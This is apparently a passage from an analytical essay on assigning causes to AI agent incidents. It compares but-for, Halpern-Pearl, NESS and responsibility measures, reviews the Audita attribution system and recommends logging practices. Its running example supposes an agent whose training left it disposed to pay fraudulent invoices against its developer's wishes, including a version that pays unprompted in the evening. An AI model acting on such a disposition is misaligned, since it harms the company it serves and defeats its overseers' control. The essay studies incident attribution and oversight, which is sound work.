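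The experiment shows that agreement among copies is poor evidence of a faithful replay. It does not show that such errors would mislead an investigator, because the final outcome was the same throughout and no language model took part. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want anyone who reports a cause based on re-running to also report how often an unaltered replay matched the original. They found no existing method that does this. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) likewise separates the question of which reconstructed states are fit for causal analysis from the analysis itself.

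Some variables cannot be re-run. Investigators cannot put the company's reviewer back in the same situation as that afternoon, so the evidence about R has to come from approval records, testimony and how often reviewers caught similar payments.

### Systems that act partly at random

Many commercial models run on their providers' servers, where an outside investigator may be unable to reproduce the model's random choices. The investigator then has to compare how often the agent pays with and without the employee's request. If it pays in all of 50 runs with the request and in 45 of 50 without it, the investigator has to judge from those rates whether it would have paid on the afternoon in question if the employee had not asked.

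In a standard structural causal model, the background conditions must fix a definite answer about what would have happened otherwise, even if nobody can discover it. Beckers (2024), in *Nondeterministic Causal Models*, objects to this requirement with the example of a patient who went untreated and did not recover. Under the standard approach, treatment either would definitely have cured her or definitely would not have. Beckers instead lets an equation allow several values for the same inputs, so both possibilities remain open.

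He adds a rule that a variable keeps its actual value if an imagined change leaves its inputs as they were. Under this rule, if the filter had worked, the agent would still have made the payment, because nothing that influenced the agent would have changed. Without the request, the agent's input would have been different, so it might or might not have paid.

*Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws* (2023) defines such statements differently and argues that only its definition preserves the power of causal statements to predict. Beckers's rule looks better suited to an incident report, because the incident has already happened.

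*Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) loosens the but-for test to match. An outcome depends on a factor if the outcome *might* not have happened without it. In the example, the loss now depends on the employee's request, because the agent sometimes does not pay when it isn't asked to. The loss would still depend on the request if the agent failed to pay in only one out of a thousand runs without it. The test is therefore too easy to pass to be used alone for assigning responsibility, and a report should also give the rates. Here, there was a one in ten chance that the employee's silence would have prevented the loss. Beckers's earlier paper begins to add probabilities to these models, and *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) continues that work.

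### The cost of searching for causes

The but-for test needs one calculation for each factor. More refined tests require finding a witness, a situation in which changing the candidate cause removes the outcome while chosen other facts stay fixed. Any combination of variables other than the candidate and the outcome might be the right one to hold fixed. With six variables in total, there are 16 such combinations, and with 30 there are about 268 million. Testing each one might require another run of the system.

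Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, faced this problem in explaining why a simulated self-driving car crashed. They removed obstacles from the track and repeated the drive to find a smallest set of obstacles that still produced the same type of crash. An exhaustive search always finds the best explanation but is impractical in complex scenes, so they also offer a faster search that tries the most promising obstacles first but sometimes misses the best explanation.

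In *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) sample the combinations at random and give each factor a graded score. Sampling can miss a dependence that appears in only a few combinations, and in the worst case it takes as much computation as the full search. The method also requires a causal model that can already simulate the alternatives, which an investigator of a new incident is still trying to build.

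### Audita

Du and Chen's Audita system combines record-keeping with causal analysis. They designed it for factories and warehouses where language models direct groups of machines, and where the machine's maker, the software supplier, the operator and the insurer all have reason to blame one another.

Before any incident, every participant, human or machine, signs each message it sends, lists the earlier messages it is acting on and states the effect it intends. The system stores the messages in a record that every party can check and nobody can alter unnoticed. After an incident, the system analyses only messages that pass verification and reports forged or missing ones separately.

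Audita then checks whether each command's intended effect occurred and contributed to the harm. It discards any command that never took effect, even if it looks suspicious. For the remaining commands and omissions, it searches for causes and assigns each a degree of responsibility from 0 to 1. Finally, it re-runs the episode without each supposed cause and reports only those whose removal lowers the risk of harm.

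The report on each participant has four parts, which Du and Chen take from negligence law: the participant's duties, whether it breached them, whether the breach made a difference to the outcome (causation), and how serious the resulting harm was. This format records breach and causation separately, which a form with a single field for the culprit cannot do. For example, a reviewer who skipped a required check on a payment that the bank had already blocked would be in breach without having caused any loss, while a clerk who correctly forwarded a false invoice might be a cause without being in breach.

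Du and Chen tested Audita on teams of language models solving arithmetic problems. They measured how far each method's assignment of responsibility was from the true figures, with 0 as a perfect score. Audita scored 0.159, compared with 0.223 for the best rival method and 0.589 for a language model acting as judge. In at least 95% of the failures, an agent that made an error and another that should have caught it were both causes.

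Audita made no errors on simulated accidents based on 42 public reports of robot accidents. It also assigned no blame in 300 accidents that were nobody's fault, whereas the language-model judges selected a culprit every time, even with "none" as an option.

The "true" figures behind these scores come from the same theory of responsibility that Audita applies, so a perfect score shows only that the system computes the theory correctly, not that a court or an engineer would agree with it. The findings also depend heavily on the choice of duties. When Du and Chen changed only the standard of conduct, the finding of who was culpable changed in 69.8% of cases. On Who&When, whose logs nobody can re-run, a reduced version of Audita did no better than ordinary judges, scoring 40.8% for the agent and 32.1% for the step.

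The guarantees depend on three assumptions:

- **The system can be re-run exactly.** With models on a provider's servers, Audita has to fall back on repeated runs and statistics.
- **All influence passes through the recorded channel.** When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination elsewhere, some responsibility became invisible, though Audita did not shift it to anyone else.
- **Nobody steals a signing key.** Participants may still use their own keys dishonestly.

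Even when all three hold, a dishonest participant can make an innocent one a real cause of harm by making the harm depend on something that participant does in the ordinary course of work. The but-for test correctly counts the innocent act as a cause, because the harm would not have happened without it. Better records would not help, because the records are already accurate. Du and Chen staged such attacks in 600 incidents, and every attack gave the innocent party the maximum degree of responsibility. Audita never classified that party as culpable, because culpability also requires a breach of the party's own duties. This protection depends on the quality of the list of duties, but it is a strong reason not to treat a causal finding as a finding of fault.

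In the payment incident, Audita would not report the employee's request as a cause, because re-running the episode without that request would still end in the payment. Audita could identify the agent's act, the filter and the missing review, but not the disposition left by training that made the request unnecessary, because its only variables are messages and failures to perform a duty.

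## Overdetermination, when several contributions were each enough

In the payment incident, neither the employee's request nor the disposition left by training counts as a cause under the but-for test. The failed filter, the missing review and the agent's act do count, but the act fits several labels. An investigator who relies on the test can therefore classify the incident only by the filter and the review, and records it as an "oversight failure".

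An outcome is overdetermined when two or more factors were at work and each would have been enough to produce it. For example, a user's request and a model's disposition may each be enough to produce a harmful act that a working safeguard would have stopped. The but-for test counts a factor as a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it. The act would still have happened without the request or without the disposition, so of the three, the test identifies only the safeguard failure as a cause. The findings then omit misuse and misalignment, even though both were present.

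That is a fault of the but-for test. Suppose a thieving employee asks an agent to make a payment. If training left the agent with no disposition to make that payment unprompted, the request is a but-for cause of the loss. If training did leave that disposition, the request is no longer a but-for cause, even though the employee's request and the agent's payment are the same. The developer benefits from the theft in the same way, because the disposition would have been a but-for cause if nobody had asked. Each wrong prevents the other from counting as a cause, and a thief could take advantage of this by picking a badly trained agent.

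The test also implies that the act has no cause in the causal model, because neither the request nor the disposition is a but-for cause of it. This is odd, since the act could not have happened without at least one of them.

The test identifies the single fixes that would have prevented the loss, which a company needs to know when deciding what to fix first. But calling an incident "misuse" means only that the user's instructions contributed to the harm, even if the harm would have happened without them. Relying on the test would also distort statistics. If more models acquired bad dispositions, investigators would record more thefts as oversight failures and fewer as misuse, even if there were just as many thieves.

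In the equation A = max(U, T), the request and the disposition operate side by side. If the request had prevented the disposition from operating, this would be preemption, which needs a more detailed model.

### Halpern and Pearl's definition

Halpern and Pearl keep the idea behind the but-for test but let the analyst apply it in a changed situation. In their 2005 version, which Halpern restates in full, a factor is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets these conditions:

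- **AC1.** The factor and the outcome both occurred.
- **AC2(a).** The analyst can divide the model's variables into those on the causal path from the factor to the outcome and those off to the side. For some choice of values for the side variables, changing the factor removes the outcome.
- **AC2(b).** With the factor at its actual value, the outcome still occurs under those chosen values. It also occurs if the analyst applies only some of them, and if the analyst returns any of the path variables to their actual values.
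- **AC3.** The factor contains nothing superfluous, so no smaller part of it meets the other conditions.

The altered situation in AC2(a) is the witness. For the employee's request, the check goes as follows:

1. The employee asked and the company lost the money (U = 1, H = 1), so AC1 holds.
2. Put the disposition off to the side and set it to 0. If the employee does not ask, A = max(0, 0) = 0 and H = min(0, 1, 1) = 0. The loss disappears, so AC2(a) holds.
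3. Restore the request. Now A = max(1, 0) = 1 and H = 1. Leaving the disposition at 1 makes no difference to this, and neither does fixing A, F or R at their actual value of 1, so AC2(b) holds.
4. The request is a single variable, so there is nothing to remove and AC3 holds.

The request is therefore a cause of the loss. Swapping U and T in these steps shows that the disposition is also a cause. The filter, the review and the act are but-for causes, which count as causes under every version of the definition, so there is no need to consider a changed situation for them.

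AC2(b) limits the hypothetical changes an analyst may use. The 2001 version checked the outcome only with all of those changes made at once, and the computer scientists Mark Hopkins and Judea Pearl found a counterexample. One person loads a second person's gun, the second person does not fire, and a third shoots a prisoner dead. Under the 2001 version, loading the unused gun was a cause of the death, because the death would have depended on it if the second person had fired and the third had not. The 2005 version also requires the prisoner to die when the analyst removes only the third person's shot. He would survive, so loading the gun is no longer a cause. A developer who enables a dangerous tool is like the person who loaded the gun if the agent never uses the tool and causes harm another way.

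### The 2015 modification

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) simplified the second condition. The analyst may hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. AC2(b) then follows, so the definition no longer needs it.

Under this version, the employee's request is not a cause by itself. The analyst can set U to 0 but can hold T, A, F and R only at 1, and the company still loses the money. The disposition is not a cause by itself either, for the same reason. Setting both U and T to 0 prevents the loss, and neither change alone does, so the pair meets AC3. The request and the disposition are jointly a cause, and each is "part of a cause".

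The practical difference may be small. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers, 2021) reports that Halpern later suggested treating "part of a cause" as a synonym for "cause". Keeping the two terms separate still makes an incident report more informative. If the agent had paid only when a request and a bad disposition coincided, each would be a full cause under the 2015 version. A developer who reads "part of a joint cause" can therefore infer that better training alone would not have prevented the payment. The 2005 version gives the same verdict whether both factors were needed or either was enough.

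Halpern proves that every part of a cause under the 2015 version is a cause under the 2005 version. An example from the philosopher Jonathan Livengood shows that the reverse is not true. Candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2, while candidate C gets none. Under the 2005 version, the two people who voted for B are causes of A's victory. If eight of A's supporters had voted for C, A would have led C by only 9 to 8, and a switch from B to C by one of B's supporters would then have produced a tie. The 2015 version rules out this reasoning because those eight people did not vote for C. Investigators of an incident with many bystanders should be similarly careful about whom they count as causes.

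### When the same equations call for different verdicts

Halpern and Pearl's approach faces a deeper objection, which Halpern takes from work by Eric Hiddleston, Ned Hall and Christopher Hitchcock. An assassin decides not to poison a victim's coffee. A bodyguard who doesn't know this adds an antidote, and the victim survives. Most people would deny that the antidote caused the survival. Yet the victim survives if there is no poison or there is an antidote. The same "either is enough" equation links the agent's act to the request and the disposition.

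Suppose likewise that the developer's filter works perfectly on a day when nobody attempts a fraud. Under the 2005 version the filter is a cause of the company's safety that day, and under the 2015 version it is part of a joint cause. A definition that uses only the equations and the values of the variables cannot count the employee's request as a cause, or part of one, without counting the filter too.

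Halpern responds by adding a normality ordering, which ranks situations by how usual or proper they are, and ignoring any witness less normal than what actually happened. This rules out the idle filter as a cause, because its witness involves a fraud on a day when there was none. The request still counts, because its witness involves an agent with no disposition to pay false invoices, which is more normal than the actual agent. The verdicts on U and T stay the same, but they now depend partly on a judgement about what is normal.

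The choice of variables can also change which contributions count as causes of an overdetermined outcome. Suppose the developer adds a variable for "the agent paid unasked", which is 1 only if the disposition was present and the employee did not ask. The agent then pays if the employee asks or if this variable is 1, and every equation in the model is true. The variable was 0 that afternoon because the employee did ask. If we hold it at 0 and remove the request, the agent doesn't pay, so the request becomes a full cause and the disposition is no longer even part of one. Adding a variable for "the agent paid only because someone asked" would have the opposite effect, making the disposition a full cause and clearing the employee.

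Halpern considers this result desirable in the forest-fire equivalent, since a model with only one such variable reflects the modeler's interest in only one of the factors. That is reasonable when people choose their own question, but less so in an inquiry between rival parties. Halpern also gives a balanced model, with separate variables for the first factor alone, the second alone and both together. Each factor is a full cause in that model, so an investigator who receives a lopsided model can correct it by adding the missing variables.

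### The NESS test

Legal scholars reached a similar result with a different method, the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré first described it, and Richard Wright developed it for tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs. Under this test, a condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that were together enough for the outcome, and the rest of the set would not have been enough alone.

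The employee's request, the failed filter and the missing review were together enough to produce the loss, but the other two were not enough without the request, so the request is a cause. The same reasoning makes the disposition a cause, because it also forms a sufficient set with the failed filter and the missing review. The NESS test counts both the request and the disposition as causes even though another sufficient set was present in each case, which is why it succeeds where the but-for test fails.

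*The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020) expresses the test in structural equations. Conditions are sufficient for an effect if, given those conditions, the effect's equation guarantees it whatever values the other variables take. A factor is a NESS cause if a chain of such steps leads from it to the outcome, for example from the request to the act to the loss.

Beckers then adds a requirement that the factor made a difference. Suppose an agent has a scheduled job that pays any invoice nobody has asked it to pay. An honest employee says nothing about a fraudulent invoice, the job runs, and the company loses the money. Under the plain NESS test, the employee's silence is a cause of the loss because it led to the job running, which led to the payment. But the company would also have lost the money if the employee had asked for the payment, so the silence made no difference.

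Under Beckers's version, a factor is a cause only if some alternative to it would not have produced the same outcome by the same path or part of that path. The silence fails this requirement because asking would have led to the loss by part of the same path, without the scheduled job. The employee's request in the original incident meets the requirement. If the employee had not asked, the agent would still have paid, but the absence of a request would not have contributed to the payment.

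On the payment incident, every approach except the but-for test gives the request and the disposition a causal role:

| Factor | But-for test | Halpern and Pearl, 2005 | Halpern, 2015 | NESS | Beckers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U, the request | Not a cause | Cause | Part of a joint cause | Cause | Cause |
| T, the disposition | Not a cause | Cause | Part of a joint cause | Cause | Cause |
| A, the act | Cause | Cause | Cause | Cause | Cause |
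| F, the filter's failure | Cause | Cause | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| R, the missing review | Cause | Cause | Cause | Cause | Cause |

### Where the definitions agree and part

The NESS idea and Halpern's 2015 definition are more similar than they appear. Beckers combined six readings of "sufficient" with two readings of "necessary" to produce twelve definitions, and proved that one is equivalent to the 2015 version. None is equivalent to the 2001 or 2005 versions, whose witnesses can include events that never happened.

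The 2015 version and the NESS test still describe the request differently because "sufficient" means different things in each. Under the reading that matches the 2015 version, conditions are sufficient if they lead to the outcome when everything else stays as it was that afternoon. The disposition is then always in the background and can take the place of the request. Under Beckers's reading of the NESS test, the set must be sufficient without help from background conditions, so the request is necessary to its own set.

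Du and Chen's Audita system uses the 2015 definition and also checks that each command took effect. They prove that this method matches the NESS test on "monotone" models, in which adding a factor can bring about the harm but never prevent it. The payment model is monotone, since changing any variable from 0 to 1 never prevents the loss.

The NESS test and the 2005 version can disagree when one factor both helps to prevent an outcome and helps to cause it. In an example adapted from an abstract one by Beckers, an agent's main payment tool has a flaw that would let a fraud through, but someone has switched the tool off for the day. The agent therefore uses a backup tool, which also lets the fraud through. The flaw in the main tool is not a NESS cause of the loss, which seems right, because the agent never used that tool. Under the 2005 version the flaw is a cause, because the loss would have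 depended on it if the tool had been on. Adding a variable for whether the fraud passed through the main tool removes the flaw from the causes. Halpern recommends this kind of repair for such cases, but it only helps an investigator who has already noticed the problem.

### What counts as sufficient?

The main objection to the NESS test is that it doesn't make clear what counts as "sufficient". Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, imagines that Claire poisons a cup of tea and Pamela drinks it and dies. The poisoning and the drinking are not sufficient for Pamela's death if some people are immune to the poison, or if someone could have given her an antidote in time. The set of sufficient conditions then has to include her lack of immunity and the absence of an antidote, and Halpern asks where the additions stop. Pearl similarly argued that the ordinary logic of necessity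 and sufficiency cannot express what the test means.

Beckers replies that Wright relies on causal laws rather than ordinary logic. These laws run in one direction, from conditions to effect, and a structural equation can state one. Once the analyst has written H = min(A, F, R), it is clear which sets are sufficient for the loss, and things like the bank connection belong to the background conditions. This answers the objection, but it makes the NESS test as dependent on the choice of model as its rivals are.

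Beckers's own version has a different weakness, which is that it is only one of several ways to combine the NESS idea with a difference-making requirement. In his later paper, Beckers recommends a more complicated definition and leaves the exact relation between the two for future work. In the payment incident, the request and the disposition are causes under both definitions, so the choice between them does not affect the result.

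### Unequal contributions

Real contributions are seldom all-or-nothing. Halpern considers two companies that dump 100 kg and 60 kg of pollutant into a river and kill the fish. The verdict depends on how much it takes to kill them:

| Amount that kills the fish | Causes, 2005 version | Causes, 2015 version |
|---|---|---|
| 120 kg | Both companies | Both companies |
| 80 kg | The larger polluter, and the smaller one too if the larger could have dumped an amount in between, such as 50 kg | The larger polluter only |
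| 50 kg | Each company | The two companies jointly |

The middle row is the difficult one because the larger polluter's 100 kg was enough alone, but the smaller polluter's 60 kg was not. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) gives a sharper example, in which Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a whole one. Under the NESS test and the 2015 definition, Jane is not a cause of Bob's death. That result may seem tolerable if Jane gave him 1% of a lethal dose, but hardly if she gave him 99%.

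Jane's status under the 2015 definition also depends on what Julie could have done. Jane is not a cause if Julie could have given nothing, but she is part of a joint cause if the least Julie could have given was half a dose, because then Bob survives only if both women give less. Dyrkolbotn sees no reason why one person's causal role should depend on another's unused options. Beckers's version has the same problem with the smaller dose, since a factor must first pass the NESS test.

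An AI incident could easily take this form. Suppose training left an agent so inclined to pay false invoices that it would have paid this one without the employee's manipulative prompt, while the same prompt would have brought a well-trained agent close to paying but not made it pay. The prompt is then in Jane's position, and a deliberate attempt at fraud has no causal role under three of the definitions. The prompt regains a role under the 2015 definition if the best available training would still have left the agent moderately inclined to pay. Whether the user counts as a cause would then depend on the state of training methods, which is unrelated to what the user did.

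Halpern replies that the right answer in the middle case is unclear, and suggests that a measure of blame, which accounts for what each party knew, may handle it better. Halpern also argues that the available choices should matter, even those not used. If a polluter has only an on-off switch, the model should contain only those two values, but if the polluter controls the amount, the model should also contain the amounts in between.

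Dyrkolbotn prefers to read "cause" as "causal contribution", so that Jane counts as a cause whatever the size of her dose. This reading suits the label of misuse, which requires only a contribution. The 2005 definition comes closest to it, provided the model includes intermediate values. The drawback is that tiny contributions also count, so a finding of contribution should give some indication of its size.

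### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* gives the most widely used measure. A factor's degree of responsibility for an outcome is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that factor. A factor that is not a cause has degree 0.

Suppose a candidate wins an election 11–0, so no single vote made a difference. For any one voter to be decisive, five of the others would have to switch to the opponent, making the result 6–5. So k is 5, and each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the candidate instead wins 6–5, each of the six supporters is already decisive, so k is 0 and each has degree 1.

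In the payment incident, the degrees are as follows:

| Factor | Other changes needed | k | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| U, the request | Remove the disposition | 1 | 1/2 |
| T, the disposition | Remove the request | 1 | 1/2 |
| A, the act | None | 0 | 1 |
| F, the filter's failure | None | 0 | 1 |
| R, the missing review | None | 0 | 1 |

The calculation assumes the investigator knows the disposition was present. If re-runs suggest a 90% chance that the agent would have paid unasked that afternoon, the investigator can average over the two possibilities. The request's degree of responsibility is 1/2 if the disposition was present and 1 if it was not, for an average of 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55. The disposition's average is 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.45.

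### Why the degrees are not shares

The degrees for U, T, F and R add up to 3, or to 4 with the agent's act. In the 6–5 election the degrees of the winner's supporters add up to 6, and in the 11–0 election they add up to 11/6. These totals can exceed 1 because a degree of responsibility describes how close the outcome came to depending on one factor, and an outcome can depend completely on several factors at once. Du and Chen warn that the degrees "need not sum to one" across the parties.

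Courts have their own rules for harms with several sufficient causes. The four degrees can't serve as shares of the $40,000 loss because they add up to more than one. Multiplying the loss by each degree gives $40,000 for the filter, $40,000 for the review and $20,000 each for the request and the disposition, a total of $120,000, which is three times what the company lost.

Scaling the numbers down so that they add up to $40,000 creates a worse problem, because the company could pay more for having had an extra safeguard while the employee who stole the money pays less. The developer, who answers for both the filter and the training, would bear $20,000, the company about $13,300 and the employee about $6,700. If the company had instead required approval from two reviewers, either of whom could have stopped the payment, and both had missed it, each reviewer's failure would have degree 1. The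 company's portion would then rise to $20,000, while the developer's would fall to $15,000 and the employee's to $5,000.

The measure is also insensitive to the size of a contribution. Halpern describes one voter who controls eight votes and another who controls three, both supporting the winner in an 11-vote election. If the larger voter can split the block, the smaller voter has a degree of 1/2, and would still have 1/2 with a single vote against a block of 1,000. Halpern calls the definition "admittedly a naive definition" and mentions several alternatives:

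- The degree could halve with each extra change, so that it equals 1/2^k.
- Each variable could have a weight, at the cost of requiring someone to choose the weights.
- The degree could reflect how many different changes would make the factor decisive. Three of the eight possible changes to the larger voter's block would do so for the smaller voter, which gives 3/8.

All of these leave a more basic mismatch with damages. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out people's intentions and the alternative actions open to them, though they consider both necessary for moral questions. As a result, a thief's request has half the degree of responsibility of a tired reviewer's oversight. The thief could reduce it further by recruiting two accomplices to send requests that were each enough on their own. Three things would then have to change before the thief's request became decisive, and its degree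 would fall to 1/4.

Software that does produce shares doesn't solve the problem either, because it can assign responsibility to something that played no part. SHAP, a popular tool, divides a model's prediction among its inputs. Urbaniak and colleagues describe a bank that rejects every woman without checking her credit score but does check men's scores. When the bank rejects Alice, who has bad credit, SHAP tends to divide the responsibility about equally between her sex and her credit, even though the bank never checked her credit.

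### Two labels and one slot

If the employee was a thief and the agent knew that its developer did not want such payments, the incident involved both misuse and misalignment. The employee's request and the agent's disposition each contributed to the loss, and a finding of misuse does not weaken a finding of misalignment, or the reverse.

Under a scheme with room for one cause, such as the "main cause" field in the AI Incident Database, whoever classifies the incident has to choose between the human and the AI system. No rule based only on the causal model's equations and values can distinguish the two, because swapping the request and the disposition leaves both equations unchanged and both variables have the value 1. Choosing the factor with the highest degree of responsibility does not help, because the filter and the review have degree 1 and the recorded cause would again be "oversight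 failure".

The scheme's designers therefore have to break the tie by some other rule, such as naming the person before the machine, the more serious wrong, or the factor that is easiest to correct. The rule affects what people can learn from the database. If a human request always takes priority, an agent's dangerous disposition is recorded only when nobody asked for what the agent was already disposed to do. Investigators would also have little reason to look for the disposition, since they could record the request as the cause from the log alone but would have to rerun the agent without the request to find the disposition.

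## Preemption and missing oversight

In the payment incident so far, the employee's request and the agent's disposition have operated together. Suppose instead that training has left the agent inclined to pay every invoice in the company's inbox at six each evening, including those that look fraudulent, except any that someone has already asked it to pay. A false invoice arrives in the morning. At three that afternoon, the employee asks the agent to pay it, so the agent sends the money and leaves the invoice out of the evening payments.

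This is preemption, in which one factor produces the outcome and cuts off another that would otherwise have produced it. As before, neither factor passes the but-for test, because the company would have lost the money at six without the request and would still have lost it at three without the disposition. Yet the request, not the evening routine, plainly led to this payment.

### Two routes to one payment

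To represent the difference, the causal model needs a variable for each route:

- **P**: the agent paid on request.
- **Q**: the agent paid unasked, in the evening.

P = U

Q = min(T, 1 − U)

A = max(P, Q)

H = min(A, F, R)

The second equation means that the agent pays unasked only if it has the disposition and nobody has asked. On the day, U, T, F and R were all 1, so P was 1, Q was 0, and the company lost the money. *Graded Causation and Defaults* uses the same pattern for an assassin who poisons a drink while a backup is ready to do it if the first doesn't.

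Under Halpern's 2015 definition, which holds other variables only at their actual values, the check for the request goes as follows:

1. Set U to 0, so that P becomes 0.
2. Left alone, Q would now become min(1, 1) = 1 and the loss would return, which is why the request fails the but-for test.
3. Hold Q at 0, its actual value. Then A = max(0, 0) = 0 and H = 0.

The loss disappears, so the request is a cause by itself and not just part of a joint one. For the disposition:

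1. Set T to 0. Q was 0 already, so no other variable changes and the company still loses the money.
2. Holding other variables at their actual values therefore makes no difference.
3. Changing the request as well would remove the loss, but the request can do that alone once Q is held at 0. The disposition is superfluous in the pair, so it is not even part of a cause.

The 2005 definition gives the same result. It allows the analyst to set U to 0, which makes the loss depend on the disposition. But with U at 0 and the disposition present, the loss must still occur when Q returns to its actual value of 0, and it doesn't, because nobody pays.

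Lewis's chain of dependence works here, although it did not help in the original incident. Once the employee had asked, the invoice was off the evening list, so a refusal by the agent would have prevented the loss. The loss therefore depends on P, and P depends on the request.

### Losing the distinction

If an analyst leaves out P and Q, the equation becomes A = max(U, min(T, 1 − U)), which always equals max(U, T). This is the original equation, so the verdict is again overdetermination, with the request and the disposition as parts of a joint cause. *Broken Brakes and Dreaming Drivers*, by the philosopher Enno Fischer, describes a "signature" of preemption, in which the outcome comes to depend on one factor when the analyst holds some other variable at its actual value. This signature cannot appear in a model that omits the intermediate steps.

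Of the two new variables, only Q is needed for the verdict. Without it, the disposition becomes part of a joint cause again. Q represents something that did not happen, and an ordinary log may well omit it.

The equations cannot establish preemption by themselves. A party could add a variable for "the agent paid unasked" to the model of the original incident, get essentially the same equations as in this case, and so clear the training of causal responsibility. The two cases differ in how the agent works. In this case, the agent had a separate evening task and cancelled it. In the original incident, it cancelled nothing and made a single decision, to which both the request and the disposition contributed.

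Dyrkolbotn proposes a "principle of presumption", under which a possible cause counts as preempted only if there is independent evidence of the preemption. He argues that the main definitions violate this principle. In his poisoning example, nothing interfered with Jane's half dose, yet she can have no causal role under the 2015 definition. In an AI incident, the principle means that a developer who claims the request preempted the model's disposition should be able to show the cancelled task.

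An extra variable also helps with the idle filter, which seemed to be a cause of the company's safety on a day when nobody attempted a fraud. If "the filter blocked a fraud" has its own variable, that variable is 0 on such a day, so the filter no longer counts as a cause, for the same reason that the evening routine doesn't. *Graded Causation and Defaults* calls this kind of repair "arguably preferable" to an appeal to normality.

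Holding actual events fixed doesn't always work. Suppose a security team sends a simulated fraud through the system only after confirming that the filter is on, and the filter blocks it. If we hold fixed that the team sent the test, the company would have lost money without the filter, so the filter counts as having prevented a loss. But without the filter, the team wouldn't have sent the test. Most people would reject that verdict, even though the equations have the form of preemption. Deciding such cases takes a judgement about what is normal.

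### When timing decides

In the standard example of late preemption, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle stood. In early preemption, as Fischer defines it, something interrupts the backup process before the successful one finishes, as when the agent removes the invoice from its list. In late preemption, the interruption comes only when the successful process finishes, or afterward.

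Suppose the agent's routine runs at three, just as the employee's request comes in, and two transfers set off for the bank. The bank pays the first to arrive and rejects the other as a duplicate. Let P now mean that the bank accepted the requested transfer, and Q that it accepted the unasked one. The equations depend on the order of arrival:

| First to arrive | Equations | Cause of the loss |
|---|---|---|
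| The requested transfer | P = U; Q = min(T, 1 − P) | The request |
| The unasked transfer | Q = T; P = min(U, 1 − Q) | The disposition |

A few milliseconds of network delay can reverse the verdict, though the employee's intentions and the agent's training are the same in both rows.

The request can pass the but-for test if the loss is described more exactly, as a loss at two seconds past three. If the unasked transfer would have arrived a second later, the loss at that exact time depends on the request. But it also depends on the speed of the office internet connection and anything else that affected the timing.

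Du and Chen tested whether a transcript is enough to settle such questions, using simulated robot accidents with identical written records. In one version, two commands took effect, each sufficient to cause the harm, while in the other the second command never reached the machinery. Any method that reads only the transcript must return the same verdict for both versions and be wrong about one. On a measure where 0 is perfect, a language-model judge reading the whole log scored 0.017 when only one command took effect and 0.5 when both did, because it named a single culprit each time. Audita distinguished the two versions in every trial because its record includes whether each command's effect occurred. A simulator can supply that information perfectly, but a company would have to measure it.

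For each route to the harm, then, a useful log would record:

- when the process started and when it took effect, with the agent's clock and the bank's clock synchronised;
- whether the effect reached the outside world;
- what stopped it, if it did not;
- any task the agent considered and dropped, with the reason.

### Recording the disposition that never acted

If the employee was stealing and the agent knew what its developer wanted, the original incident was both misuse and misalignment. The preempted version is only misuse, because an incident counts as misalignment only if the agent's disposition helped cause the loss, and here it contributed nothing.

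The agent still has the disposition, however, and may pay another false invoice tomorrow evening. The investigator should record the disposition as a hazard, meaning a condition that could cause harm. This entry should be separate from the incident's label, which identifies what caused this loss, not what the agent is liable to do in future.

Without such entries, the statistics mislead. Suppose agents with this disposition receive 100 false invoices in a year, and dishonest employees ask them to pay 80 of these before six o'clock. The incident records will show 80 thefts and 20 payments that the agents made unprompted. Stopping the employees would prevent none of the losses, because the agents would have paid all 100 invoices by the evening, but a developer might conclude from the records that it would prevent 80. More thefts would also make the agents look safer, because each theft replaces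 a payment the agents would have made unprompted.

An investigator who re-runs the afternoon without the request has to continue past six to find the hazard. If the re-run stops at five past three, the agent will not have paid anything, so the request will look like a but-for cause and the agent will look harmless. The entry should give the conditions under which the agent paid, how often it did so, and where else the agent is in use.

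In the reverse case, the agent acts first. Its routine runs at noon and pays the false invoice. At three the thief asks for the same payment, and the agent replies that it has already paid. The request and the disposition swap places in the equations, so the disposition is a cause and the request is not. The thief tried to cause harm, but the attempt did not contribute to this loss.

This clears the thief of responsibility only for the request. If the thief also planted the invoice in the inbox, that separate act needs its own variable. The agent would have had nothing to pay without the invoice, so planting it is a but-for cause and the incident is misuse after all.

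The table assumes a thief who did not plant the invoice and an agent that knew its developer did not want the payment:

| What happened | Label | Separate entry |
|---|---|---|
| The request and the disposition operated together | Misuse and misalignment | None needed |
| The request came first and cut off the disposition | Misuse | Hazard: the agent's disposition |
| The agent acted first and cut off the request | Misalignment | Attempted misuse |

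The failures of the filter and the review remain but-for causes in every row, so "oversight failure" can apply throughout.

The developer's training is the same in the first two rows. Cancelling the task removes misalignment from the incident's label but doesn't improve the model, so a company should not decide whether to retrain a model based on incident labels alone.

### Oversight and omissions

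The filter and the reviewer contributed to the loss by failing to act. The legal scholar Richard Wright explains in *Causation (Contribution) and the “No Worse Off” Limitation on Liability* that an omission usually contributes to harm by causing the failure of a process that would have prevented it. The number of such processes, and whether they depended on one another, affects which failures pass the but-for test.

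The filter and the review are independent safeguards. Either could have stopped the payment alone, so when both fail, each failure is a but-for cause. A fatal crash in Florida was similar. A Tesla driver bent down to pick up a dropped phone, and the car ran through a T-intersection. The car's design let the driver override the automatic braking by pressing the accelerator. A jury held both Tesla and the driver liable. Wright (2025), in *Rethinking the Saunders braking case*, considers both the driver's inattention and the car's failure to stop but-for causes, assuming that an attentive driver would have had time to brake.

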